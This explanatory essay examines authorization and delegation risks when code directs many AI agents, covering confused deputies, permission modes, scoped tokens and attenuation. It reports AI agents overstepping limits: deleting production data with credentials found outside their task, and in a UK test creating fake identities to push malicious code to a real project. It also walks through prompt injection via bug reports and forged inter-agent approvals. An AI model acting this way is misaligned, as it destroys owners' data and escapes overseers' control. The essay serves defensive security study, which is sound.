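# Security risks of user-written code that directs AI agents across machines

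## What orchestration code is and what happens when it runs

Orchestration code is a program that starts several AI agents, gives each a subtask and combines their results. Programmers use it for work too large for one agent, such as searching a big codebase for security flaws or translating it into another programming language. The agents can act on the programmer's laptop, in the data centres of several cloud providers and on services that other organisations run.

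Security engineers ask three things about an action on a computer system: whose permission it used (authorization), who and what caused it (provenance), and what exactly happened (auditing). The answers are usually easy to find when one person types one command on one machine. Orchestration code makes them harder to find because it separates the person who wanted something done, the program's author, the model that chose the action and the service that carried it out. One proposed remedy is to allow or refuse actions at a shared point that the program's author does not control.

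### Agents, tools and credentials

An agent is a language model that a surrounding program runs in a loop. The program gives the model a list of tools and their descriptions. The model outputs a structured request, for example to run a shell command or query a database. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. A request that reads or changes something outside the model is a tool call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts low-risk reads as well as consequential writes, because both need permission. Many tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for linking models to outside services. The same paper cites a count of 177,436 tools that appeared in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

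Most services require a credential, which is a key, token or role that the service accepts as proof that a caller may do what it requests. The simplest is a static API key, a secret string. It is a bearer token, meaning it works for whoever holds it, so the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from an intruder with a copy. Other tokens restrict the holder to certain operations, but only coarsely. For example, a permission to send email does not limit who receives the email, what it is about or which task it serves.

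A subagent is an agent that orchestration code or another agent launches to do one subtask. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each subagent has its own instructions and its own context window, which is the text a model can take into account at once. The subagent returns a summary, while the search results and file contents stay in its context window.

### Moving the plan into a script

In an ordinary Claude Code session, the model is the orchestrator. It decides what to start next after each result, and every result takes up room in its context window. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) lists three ways this goes wrong on long jobs. The model may stop early, such as after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It tends to favour its own findings when asked to check them. It also loses track of the original goal as Claude Code summarises older text, and a summary can omit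 constraints such as "don't do X".

Dynamic workflows, which Anthropic released in May 2026, move the plan into a JavaScript program. The model normally writes this script for each task, and a separate runtime executes it in the background. The script holds the loops, branches and intermediate results, so only the final answer returns to the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, scripts mainly use three calls. `agent()` starts one subagent with a written prompt, `pipeline()` runs one for each item in a list, and `parallel()` runs a set of subagents at the same time and waits for all of them to finish.

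Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how Jarred Sumner used workflows to port Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. Hundreds of agents worked in parallel, with two reviewers on each file, and produced roughly 750,000 lines of code in eleven days.

The runtime lets a script interact only with its subagents. The script cannot open a file, run a shell command or load a library, so every outside effect of a workflow comes from a subagent's tool call. The code is short and does nothing dangerous by itself, but a reviewer can see only which subtasks it will assign, not which commands the subagents will choose. Even the subtasks may be unknown in advance, since a script can build a prompt from an earlier subagent's result.

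By default, up to 16 agents can run at once. The user can raise that limit to 256, but one run can start at most 1,000 agents in total. Claude Code normally displays a warning when a run exceeds 25 agents or a projected 1.5 million tokens (the units of text that models process), but it does not slow the run. The user can inspect each agent's prompt and recent tool calls, and can pause or stop the run, but cannot give the script new instructions midway. Anthropic advises users who want to sign off between stages to make each stage a separate workflow.

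A subtask that publishes or deletes something may do so more than once, because agents can be restarted. An agent whose output stalls starts again from the same prompt, up to five times. It does not have the transcript of the previous attempt, but any files that attempt changed stay changed. If a user relaunches a stopped run, Claude Code repeats a failed agent and every agent that started after it, including those that had already finished.

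### Approving a run

Before a workflow starts, Claude Code may show a prompt with the planned phases and an option to read the raw script, depending on the permission mode (the setting that determines which actions need the user's consent). The table combines Anthropic's launch rules with the list of actions that run without a prompt in its *Choose a permission mode*.

| Permission mode | Prompt before a workflow starts | Tool calls that run without a question |
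| :- | :- | :- |
| Manual | Every run, unless the user has switched the prompt off for that workflow in that project | Reads |
| Accept edits | As in Manual | Reads, file edits and common file commands |
| Auto | First launch only | Everything, subject to background safety checks |
| Bypass permissions | None | Everything, with a few exceptions |
| Non-interactive runs | None; the session's permission rules decide whether the workflow may start | Depends on the mode; Manual if the user sets none |

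Auto mode matters most in practice because it is Anthropic's default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. A developer who keeps the default confirms the first workflow, and every later one starts without a prompt. A setting called ultracode removes that first confirmation and the warning about large runs. It also has the model plan a workflow for each substantive task.

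A user can also request a workflow by including the word "ultracode" in a typed prompt. Before version 2.1.210, the keyword also worked when it reached the session in a comment on a pull request (a proposed change to a codebase) or in an automatic message from another service. An outsider could therefore have triggered a workflow by getting the word into one of these. It now works only in prompts the user types.

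Approval of the launch is separate from permission for each tool call. Subagents use the permission rules of the user's session and by default inherit most of its tools, including MCP tools. Subagents cannot start workflows. If the main session is in auto, accept-edits or bypass mode, every subagent runs in that mode, whatever its definition specifies. In a Manual session, a subagent's definition can select a looser mode, but not bypass.

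In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. It checks a subagent's task description before the subagent starts, its individual actions as it works, and its final report. A flagged report still arrives, but with a warning at the top. The classifier blocks mass deletion on cloud storage by default. However, the user's own rules apply first, and a call that matches an "allow" rule normally runs without reaching the classifier. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows every shell command, and leaves narrow ones in force. Anthropic recommends adding narrow rules before a long run so that the agents do not stop to ask for permission. This is sensible for a build command but risky for a storage tool that can delete data as well as list it. Anthropic warns that auto mode "reduces permission prompts but does not guarantee safety".

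These details change every few weeks, so what a user has consented to depends partly on the installed version. In late June, Anthropic (2026) changed Claude Code to pass permission requests from background subagents to the main session instead of automatically denying the calls. On 3 November, Anthropic (2026) added a notice for when auto mode's check returns no answer about a subagent's call, which the main view had not shown before. Six days later, it stopped showing permission prompts for tool calls made by "mods", a type of extension, even where the user's rules require a prompt. Rules that forbid a call still apply to mods.

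### Cloud agents that start cloud agents

A Claude Code workflow starts all its agents from one session. Warp, a company that makes a command-line terminal and a platform for coding agents, lets an agent in the cloud start further agents, each in its own cloud environment. Warp's *Multi-agent orchestration* describes a structure exactly one level deep, in which a parent agent starts children that cannot start agents themselves. The parent is a model, so it keeps the plan and writes each child's prompt when it launches that child. The children may run different software from the parent, so Warp's own agent can direct copies of Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

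A schedule, a Slack message or another program can start the parent. In one of Warp's patterns, a scheduled parent starts a child for every open pull request, and each child posts its review as a comment. The `/orchestrate` and `/plan` commands in Warp's app instead show the user a proposed division of the work and wait for approval. The user also approves the model, the environment and the host machine, which every child inherits unless the parent overrides them for a particular child. A child that has finished resumes work if the parent sends it a new message.

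### Three kinds of author

A developer may write the script by hand. Anthropic's staff call the older, hand-built programs static workflows and note that they tend to be generic because one script has to cover every case. The developer knows the code but not what the subagents will read or decide.

A person who approves a script written by a model knows only as much about it as they chose to read. Many will look only at the list of phases. In auto mode, the recorded consent may have been given for a different script.

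A script can also come from a third party. Claude Code loads workflows from a folder inside a code repository, so everyone who copies the repository receives them. Plugins (packages of extensions) can also include workflows. If a repository's workflow has the same name as one of the user's personal workflows, the repository's version runs. When a user selects "don't ask again", the consent applies to the workflow's name and path, so it still applies if a repository update changes the file.

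Anthropic limits what such packages can do. Agent definitions in a plugin cannot set their own permission mode, connect their own MCP servers or attach hooks, which are commands that run automatically at fixed points. Definitions in a repository can do more, but their servers and hooks load only after the user has marked the folder as trusted. A repository's settings file cannot put a session into auto or bypass mode. These limits do not apply to the text of the subtasks, where a malicious author can write anything.

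### An illustrative release script

Consider an invented case. A developer has written a script that works through 40 open bug reports before a software release:

```javascript
export const meta = {
  name: 'prepare-release',
  description: 'Work through open issues before a release',
}

const results = await pipeline(args.issues, n =>
  agent(`Read issue ${n} on the code host. Check that the
    release branch contains the fix. Remove leftover test
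    files from cloud storage and verify the affected
    records in the database.`, { label: `issue-${n}` }),
)

return results.filter(Boolean)
```

The script starts 40 subagents, one for each report. Their commands run on the developer's laptop and connect to the code host, file storage in one cloud and a database in another. Each service has its own credential, which the commands find in the laptop's configuration files. The storage credential gives access to both the production and test buckets (named containers for files). The session is in auto mode with the optional command sandbox off. The developer has also added an allow rule for the storage provider's command-line tool so that the run doesn't stall.

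Subagent 17 reads its bug report and then deletes a production storage bucket. The classifier would have blocked a mass deletion by default, but the allow rule lets the command through before the classifier can block it. In Manual mode, without that rule, the developer would have been asked to approve the deletion. If each subagent ran five commands that needed approval, this would have been one of 200 requests.

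### Principals and sources of trouble

A principal is a person, organisation, agent or service whose authority a system can represent, limit and record. Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals behind a tool call in five layers, numbered 0 to 4.

| Layer | Principal | In the release script |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 0 | User | The developer who starts the run |
| 1 | Operator | The employer, which configures the agents and issues the credentials |
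| 2 | Orchestrator | The script, with the Claude Code session that launches it |
| 3 | Subagent | Each of the 40 agents |
| 4 | Endpoint | The code host, the storage service and the database |

Legitimate authority starts with the user, and every action further down the chain should stay within what that user delegated. Endpoints both receive requests and supply data to agents. For example, the code host supplies the bug reports that the subagents read.

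This five-layer scheme doesn't fully fit orchestration code. Layer 2 is a model that plans the work and decides when to act, but in a workflow a script does much of that. The script's author may be the user, a model, or a stranger who isn't in any of the five layers.

Several different causes could explain the deleted bucket, and in each case the storage service receives a valid key. The simplest is a mistake by the developer. The prompt in the example tells subagents to remove "leftover test files" without naming a bucket, so a subagent has to guess which one the developer means.

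A malicious author could have deliberately written a subtask to delete the bucket and published it in a shared repository. The developer's approval and storage key would then allow the author's code to delete the bucket.

The bug report itself could be the cause. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as text in the same context window, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows them. Anyone who can file a bug report could write that the fix requires emptying a certain bucket. A subagent that obeyed would be what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its own legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. Claude Code scans tool results for such text before the model reads them. For workflows that sort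 public reports, Anthropic also suggests a "quarantine", in which agents that read untrusted content may not take high-privilege actions and separate agents carry those out. The release script lacks this separation, because each subagent both reads a report and can delete data.

Someone who steals a copy of the storage key could delete the data from another computer without using an agent. If this happened during the run, an investigator who found the developer's key in the storage log might wrongly blame subagent 17.

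Finally, the model may exceed its task with no attacker involved. Suppose the report includes a passing remark that an old bucket costs money, and the subagent deletes the bucket. Anthropic, in its account of auto mode, attributes several incidents to an "overeager" model that took initiative the user had not intended. Surapani and colleagues base their analysis on this possibility. They assume that models are unreliable rather than malicious, and they treat a model's output as only one input to the decision about permission.

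## Authority: whose permission a subtask uses

The storage service deleted the production bucket because the developer's key permitted it. A key can show whose account a request comes from, but not whether the developer or anyone else wanted the bucket deleted.

### Identity, permission and ability

Authentication verifies who is making a request, while authorization determines what that requester may do. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), defined authorizing as granting a principal access to certain information. For tool calls, Surapani and colleagues define authorization as deciding whether policy, task scope and delegation allow a particular action. An agent with a valid token can therefore still lack authority for the request it makes.

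Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call by seven items: the chain of principals behind it, the operation, the target, the arguments, the delegated scope, the time and session, and the evidence of where the request came from. A storage service usually receives little more than a key, an operation and a target. The key has to represent the whole chain of principals, and the request doesn't describe the task.

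An agent's ability is separate from its authority. It can do whatever its tools, network connection and the credentials it can reach make possible, whether or not anyone wants it done. Engineers often call this ability "capability", but the word also has an older meaning in computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object it names.

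A computer system can allow an act that nobody authorised. Saltzer and Schroeder count a change to stored information as unauthorised if it goes against the wishes of the person who controls that information. They add that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user, which they call the biggest complication. By this standard the deletion was unauthorised, although every computer involved permitted it.

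### Ambient authority and least privilege

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call authority ambient when a program exercises it without selecting it. They compare this to doors that have no keys and open by themselves for the right people. On Unix, for example, a program that opens a file supplies only the file's name, and the operating system checks the account running the program.

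The release script relies on ambient authority too. Subagent 17's command named a bucket, and the storage provider's command-line tool read the developer's key from a configuration file. The subagent did not have to select that key or identify what else the key gave access to.

Many systems attach to each object an access control list, which names the principals that may use it. Someone has to keep these lists up to date, so they usually name user accounts, which change less often than running programs. In 2003, Miller and colleagues knew of no such system that treated each running program as a separate principal. Orchestration code can create 40 subagents in a minute, and the laptop's operating system identifies them all as the developer.

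Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. A subagent working on one bug report needs to read that report and the release branch, delete some files in the test bucket and look up a few database records. The release script instead lets all 40 subagents use the developer's full access to three services.

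Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. A programmer can read a backup script and list the files it will touch, but a subagent chooses its commands as it works, so whoever sets its permissions has to predict what it will need. If the prediction is too narrow, the run stalls. Saltzer and Schroeder presented least privilege and their other design principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

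### Hardy's compiler

The standard example of a confused deputy comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It is a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The story is set about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

1. Tymshare kept the compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers could run it and name a file to receive debugging output.
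2. Staff changed the compiler to collect statistics on how customers used the programming language. It wrote them to a file in SYSX called STAT.
3. To make this possible, staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.
4. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL.
5. A customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output.
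6. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The operating system found the license and agreed, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources. Its license covered the statistics, and the customer's own permissions should have covered the debugging output. It had no way to specify to the operating system which of the two to use. Hardy points out that the code for debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when staff added the license, and to find the fault, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

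The obvious fixes don't work. If the compiler refused to write to any file in SYSX, it might block customers who had a legitimate reason to write there. If it refused only BILL, someone would have to update it for every new sensitive file. Tymshare did add a command that let a program state which of two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two, and some authority had nothing to do with files. By the last time Hardy wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

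Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, each of which both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and each customer would supply one for the output file. A customer without access to BILL could not supply one for BILL.

This solution carries over only partly to AI agents. The compiler's code fixes what it will write to each file, and capabilities let it specify which permission to use for each write. A language model has no such fixed plan. Capabilities limit what a subagent can reach, but if it needs one for the test bucket and another for production, a sentence in a bug report may still cause it to use the wrong one.

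### How orchestration code multiplies the problem

A Tymshare customer could misdirect the compiler only through the name of an output file, whereas any text a subagent reads can mislead it. The release script runs 40 subagents with the same keys, so an attacker needs to mislead only one of them.

Passing work between subagents opens another route. Suppose the developer splits the job, so that one subagent reads the public report and another deletes files:

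```javascript
const report = await agent(`Read issue ${n} and list
  any leftover test files that should go.`)

await agent(`Delete the files listed here: ${report}`)
```

The subagent that deletes files never sees the bug report, but the report can still influence it, because the script pastes the first subagent's answer into the second one's instructions. If the report's author wrote that the production bucket is a leftover, and the first subagent repeats this, the claim appears in the same prompt as the developer's own words, and the second subagent may act on it.

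Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way around authorization because instructions in untrusted content from a service are carried out with the authority of the user at the top of the chain. The separation in the example would work better if the first subagent could return only file names from a fixed list and the script checked those names before using them.

### Every check passes

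The deletion by subagent 17 passed five checks.

| Check | What it compares | Result |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Launch of the workflow | The run and the developer's consent | The developer had agreed to let workflows start |
| Claude Code's permission rules | The command and the allow rule | The command uses the storage tool, so the rule matches |
| The laptop's operating system | The account running the command and the owner of the configuration file | They are the same, so the command can read the key |
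| Authentication at the storage service | The key and the service's records | The key is valid |
| Authorization at the storage service | The operation and the permissions attached to the key | The key permits deletion in both buckets |

Each check worked correctly, but nobody had decided that this bucket should be deleted. The employer had allowed this developer to delete production buckets, perhaps for occasional maintenance. The developer had allowed subagents to remove leftover test files and to use the storage tool without asking. The allow rule for that tool comes closest to such a decision, but it doesn't specify what a subagent may delete with the tool.

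A key that worked only on the test bucket would have blocked the deletion, whatever led the subagent to attempt it. It would also have limited what a thief could do with the key. It would not stop a subagent from deleting the wrong files inside the test bucket. One way to provide such a key is an attenuated token, which carries less authority than the credential it comes from.

### Flaws in the software around the model

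Subagent 17's case assumes that the agent software applies its own rules correctly. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines that assumption for OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers. OpenClaw's runtime is the code that builds prompts, reads the model's output, loads extensions and carries out tool calls. Every part of the runtime has the full privileges of the user who started it, with no internal boundary to contain a fault in one part.

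Ordinary programming faults can therefore have serious effects. A permission check gives no protection if it runs after the action it should control, or if an extension's setup code runs before the check. A model's refusal also gives no protection if the code that reads the model's output discards the refusal.

Zhang and colleagues collected 446 publicly disclosed flaws from the OpenClaw code repository. They sorted weaknesses into five classes: prompt handling, execution of tools and extensions, permission and isolation, network communication, and authentication and authorization. They used 229 of the disclosures to write search rules for Semgrep and CodeQL, two programs that scan source code for flaws, and tested the rules on the other 217. Semgrep found 21.7% of the test flaws with its standard rules and 66.8% with the new ones. CodeQL found 13.8% with its standard rules and 75.1% with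 the new ones.

These figures measure how well the scanners find flaws that people had already found in one project. They do not measure how many flaws remain or how other agents compare. When Zhang and colleagues tried the rules on current code, a person had to sort through many false alarms. The audit also leaves out failures that depend on a model's judgement. It would not have flagged subagent 17's deletion, where the permission rule worked as designed.

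### Forged approvals between agents

A common safeguard is to have one agent review a task before another carries it out. This gives attackers a new target, because they can forge the approval. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four components. A Supervisor, which was ordinary code, passed each task to a Researcher that gathered information, then to a Validator that reviewed the task, and then to an Executor that could change a database of 1,000 email records. The Researcher and Validator used the same language model. The team ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times under each main condition.

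In one attack, the team replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals without consulting the model. When the Executor trusted these approvals, it carried out every unsafe task, as expected, since no review took place. The team also tested an Executor that checked each request itself, requiring a signed token tied to the task and looking up the action in a separate policy. This Executor carried out no unsafe actions, even though the forged approvals continued.

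The other attack was closer to a prompt injection. The Researcher retrieved a document containing a fabricated approval, and the Validator read the resulting summary without learning its source. The Validator approved none of the unsafe tasks, even with the Executor's checks off. However, it often treated the forged approval as a warning sign and rejected safe tasks too, 59.3% of them with the Executor's checks off and 49.1% with them on. The team attributes this difference to variation in the model's judgement.

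This is some evidence that agents don't accept every claim of authority, but it comes from one model and one kind of forged claim. An attacker who wanted to disrupt the work would have succeeded. The team then added another model call to remove suspicious claims before the review. Wrongly blocked tasks fell to 7.4%, but the Validator now approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, or about three of 72. The Executor's checks stopped those as well.

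Safin and colleagues also tested the two checks separately, in a single run of the 60 tasks, against an attacker who had the secret used to sign tokens. The signature check alone gave no protection, while the policy check alone stopped every unsafe action. They write that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". The developer's storage key has the same weakness, because a valid key does not show that the holder's plan is acceptable.

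The policy's perfect score calls for some caution because, in the main tests, the policy copied the labels that the team used to grade the results. A hand-written list of permitted actions and resources, which did not use the labels, also let no unsafe action through. But the same team wrote that list, and it agreed with the label on every task, whereas a company's real policy will sometimes be wrong.

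### The UK test of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that some agents in its tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise on simulated networks, run 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

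In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press for approval, which a maintainer refused. AISI noticed the activity because data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

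AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, but the same access also allowed them to submit malicious code. No agent broke out of its test environment. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, as opposed to a containment failure, in which an agent defeats a security control. Creating a fake identity doesn't require a stolen key, so narrower credentials would not have been enough, and least privilege has to cover network access too.

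One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Agents in later runs found and used them, so one agent's output became instructions for others even though AISI had not connected the agents through orchestration code.

AISI contributed to this by switching off the developers' filters against hacking and by not telling the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the exercise had no solution within the rules. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

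Later experiments give reason to doubt that clearer instructions would have helped. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put the model into simulated versions of the exercise. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The team found similar results in models from other companies. An agent's correct description of its limits is therefore weak evidence that it will keep to them.

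The conditions were unusual, and AISI knew of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. AISI has since tightened its controls, and Anthropic notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests.

### A token for domain names

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database. He wrote that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted it in nine seconds with one call to Railway, the company's hosting provider.

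The agent had been doing routine work in a test environment when a credential failed to match. To fix the problem, it looked for a token that would let it delete a storage volume, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove domain names, but Railway also accepted it for deleting production volumes and did not ask for confirmation. Railway kept backups in the same volume, so deleting it erased them too.

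The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advises some caution, since part of the story rests on the agent's own explanation. It also reports that the company recovered the data. The incident still broadly resembles the release script. The token was valid and Railway's rules allowed the call, but nobody at PocketOS had approved a deletion or given the agent that token for its task.

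### Are these ordinary permission errors?

Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls for a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. The Financial Times had reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, decided to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working on, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. In its public statement, Amazon argued that such incidents can happen "with any developer tool—AI-powered or not". It also said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as adding that this was in one of 39 regions.

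By default, Kiro requests authorisation before it acts. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer involved in the December incident had "broader permissions than expected" (*Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*).

This argument has considerable merit. Hardy's compiler destroyed its billing records without any AI. A person or a faulty script could also have misused Railway's token, and a narrower token would have protected PocketOS from either of them as well as from an AI agent.

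Excess permission made the deletions possible, but it doesn't fully explain why they happened. An overly powerful token can go years without causing trouble if every program that holds it does one fixed thing. A script written to manage domain names, for example, would have used the PocketOS token only for that. The agent instead met an obstacle, searched for a credential, and used the token in a way its owners had not considered.

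AISI's experience supports this. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable, so the newer agents had the same permission.

People also improvise around obstacles, and one incident cannot show whether people or AI tools make such errors more often. Gizmodo's reply that a person could have made the error at Amazon but didn't is therefore weak. The safeguards around human engineers are more informative. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* relays claims by the Financial Times's sources that the AI tools had the same permissions as human workers without the approval step that human work would usually need. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access.

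An employer can give an engineer broad permissions partly because colleagues review the work and the engineer knows which systems matter. Giving an agent the same permissions does not ensure that its work gets the same review, and the agent may lack that knowledge. The objection is therefore right that narrower permissions are much of the remedy, but it is wrong if it means that permissions suitable for a person also suit that person's agents.

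Narrowing permissions also has limits. Some subtasks require deleting production data, such as when a customer asks a company to erase an account. If the account is already known, the agent's permission can be restricted to that account. But if the agent must first work out which account the customer means, it needs wider access, and it can choose the wrong account and erase it with a valid key.

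## Delegation: passing on less authority and taking it back

Each subagent in the release script could have a permission that covers only its own bug report and expires when the job ends, instead of sharing the developer's storage key. Existing standards offer several ways to do this, but much of the protection disappears when a subagent calls another company's service.

### Delegation, impersonation and sharing a key

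In delegation, one principal acts for another within limits, and both remain identifiable. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes this from impersonation, where a service cannot tell the helper from the person it represents. Sharing a key is cruder than either, because the helper gets the original credential instead of a new one.

| Arrangement | What subagent 17 presents | Whom the storage service can identify | Possible limits |
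| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Shared key | The developer's own key | The developer | Only those that also bind the developer |
| Impersonation | A new token in the developer's name | The developer | Fewer operations, a short life, a single use |
| Delegation | A new token with both names in it | The developer and subagent 17 | As for impersonation, plus rules on who may act for the developer |

The names in a token don't determine what it permits. An impersonation token can grant very few rights, and a delegation token can grant every right the developer has. Narrow limits would have protected the production bucket, while a second name in the token would have helped an investigator afterwards.

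*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) treats delegation without any limits as impersonation and says agents should never impersonate users. It also lists the limits a delegation can have: a subset of actions or resources, conditions such as a region, an expiry time, a maximum number of further hand-offs, and approval by several people.

### Attenuation

Attenuation is the rule that authority may shrink at each hand-off but never grow. Let A₀ be the set of actions the developer authorises for a run, and Aₙ the set of actions allowed to whoever holds the authority after n hand-offs. The rule requires Aₙ₊₁ ⊆ Aₙ at every step, so Aₙ ⊆ A₀ however long the chain is. Even if a hijacked subagent started a hundred helpers, none of them would gain authority for any action outside A₀.

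Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, turn this rule into a working check. DelegateGuard is a program that sits between agents and their tools and decides which requests go through. It represents each permission as a grant with seven parts:

G = (h, p, L, O, S, d, r)

Here h is the holder and p the purpose. L is a set of labels for the kinds of data the holder may carry, O the set of operations, and S the set of destinations, which the paper calls sinks. The number d limits further hand-offs, and r records whether someone has revoked the grant. A holder can create a child grant only if its own grant is still active, d is above zero, and all of these hold:

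```
purpose(child)       lies within   purpose(parent)
labels(child)        ⊆             labels(parent)
operations(child)    ⊆             operations(parent)
destinations(child)  ⊆             destinations(parent)
depth(child)         <             depth(parent)
```

Purposes work like folder paths, so "release/clean-up/issue-17" lies within "release/clean-up". Because the depth falls at every step, each chain has to end.

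For subagent 17, the developer's session could hold a grant for clean-up work and pass on a smaller one.

| Part of the grant | Session | Subagent 17 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Holder | The Claude Code session | Subagent 17 |
| Purpose | release/clean-up | release/clean-up/issue-17 |
| Data labels | Test files | Test files |
| Operations | Delete, delegate | Delete |
| Destinations | Test bucket | Test bucket |
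| Further hand-offs | 1 | 0 |
| Revoked | No | No |

(Tran-Truong and colleagues designed the scheme for actions that move data. Treating a bucket as the destination of a deletion stretches it slightly.)

When subagent 17 requests an action, the monitor checks that the holder, purpose, operation, labels and destination match the grant, and that nobody has revoked the grant or any grant it derives from. If any check fails, the monitor refuses the request. For example, it refuses a request to delete the production bucket because the grant doesn't cover that destination.

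Subagent 17 also has to read its bug report and look up database records. It needs a separate grant for that because the monitor checks operations and destinations independently. If one grant listed "read" and "delete" as operations and the test bucket and the database as destinations, the subagent could delete database records. Token exchange has the same problem. A client that requests several scopes (named permissions) for several services is asking for every scope at every service, which Jones and colleagues describe as a Cartesian product.

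None of this helps if subagent 17 can still use the developer's original key from the laptop's configuration file, because commands sent with that key never reach the monitor. Tran-Truong and colleagues say a deployment must route every tool call, message and memory write through the monitor, and must also stop agents from opening their own network connections.

DelegateGuard relies on a trusted component to write the grant at the top of the chain. The prototype used templates for this, and in practice the component could draw on company policy and the user's confirmation. The script's author can't be trusted to write this grant. A malicious author would include the production bucket, and every later step would then correctly attenuate a grant that was too broad from the start.

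Attenuation also needs a definition of "smaller". Ibrahim and Li point out that it requires an ordering of permissions, which depends on the field. Access to a folder is plainly smaller than access to the bucket that contains it. But neither "delete one test file" nor "read every customer record" includes the other, so a program cannot treat either as an attenuated version of the other.

### Token exchange

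Most online services that support delegation use OAuth, a family of standards that lets users give other programs access without sharing their passwords. An authorization server issues those programs tokens with limited scopes. Token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 8693 in 2020, lets a program trade one token for another.

Suppose the Claude Code session holds a token for the developer and wants one for subagent 17. The exchange would go like this:

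1. The session sends the developer's token to the authorization server, along with a token that identifies subagent 17.
2. It names the target, here the storage service, and the scope it wants.
3. The server validates both tokens and applies its own policy.
4. The server issues a new token, perhaps for a single minute, as in one of the standard's examples.

If the session leaves out the token that identifies subagent 17, the result can only be impersonation. With it, the server can record both parties in the new token. The contents might look like this:

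```json
{
  "sub": "developer@example.com",
  "aud": "https://storage.example.net",
  "scope": "test-bucket:delete",
  "act": {
    "sub": "subagent-17",
    "act": { "sub": "release-session" }
  }
}
```

The top-level "sub" field identifies the person whose authority the token carries, and "aud" identifies the service that should accept it. The outer "act" field holds the current actor, and any "act" field inside it holds an earlier one. If subagent 17 started a helper, the chain would have one more "act" field.

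The chain is of limited use for access control, because a service that receives the token must base its decision only on the top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so a storage service that follows the standard can't refuse a request on the grounds that it passed through a suspicious agent two steps earlier.

The standard also doesn't require each new token to be narrower than the last. Jones and colleagues say that it may be, and they suggest limited scopes and short lifetimes, but they leave the decision to each authorization server. In *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that the "act" field records who took part but not what limits applied at each step. They also note that the authorization server writes this field without cryptographic confirmation from the delegating agent. The storage service therefore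 has to trust that server completely.

An authorization server may also accept exchange requests without checking who is asking. Jones and colleagues warn that a thief could then trade one stolen token for several others.

### Macaroons and machine-bound tokens

Every token exchange involves a request to a server, but with a macaroon, a token format from 2014, any holder can add restrictions without contacting anyone. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) calls this a natural fit for chains of agents, since a holder can narrow the token's authority but never widen it.

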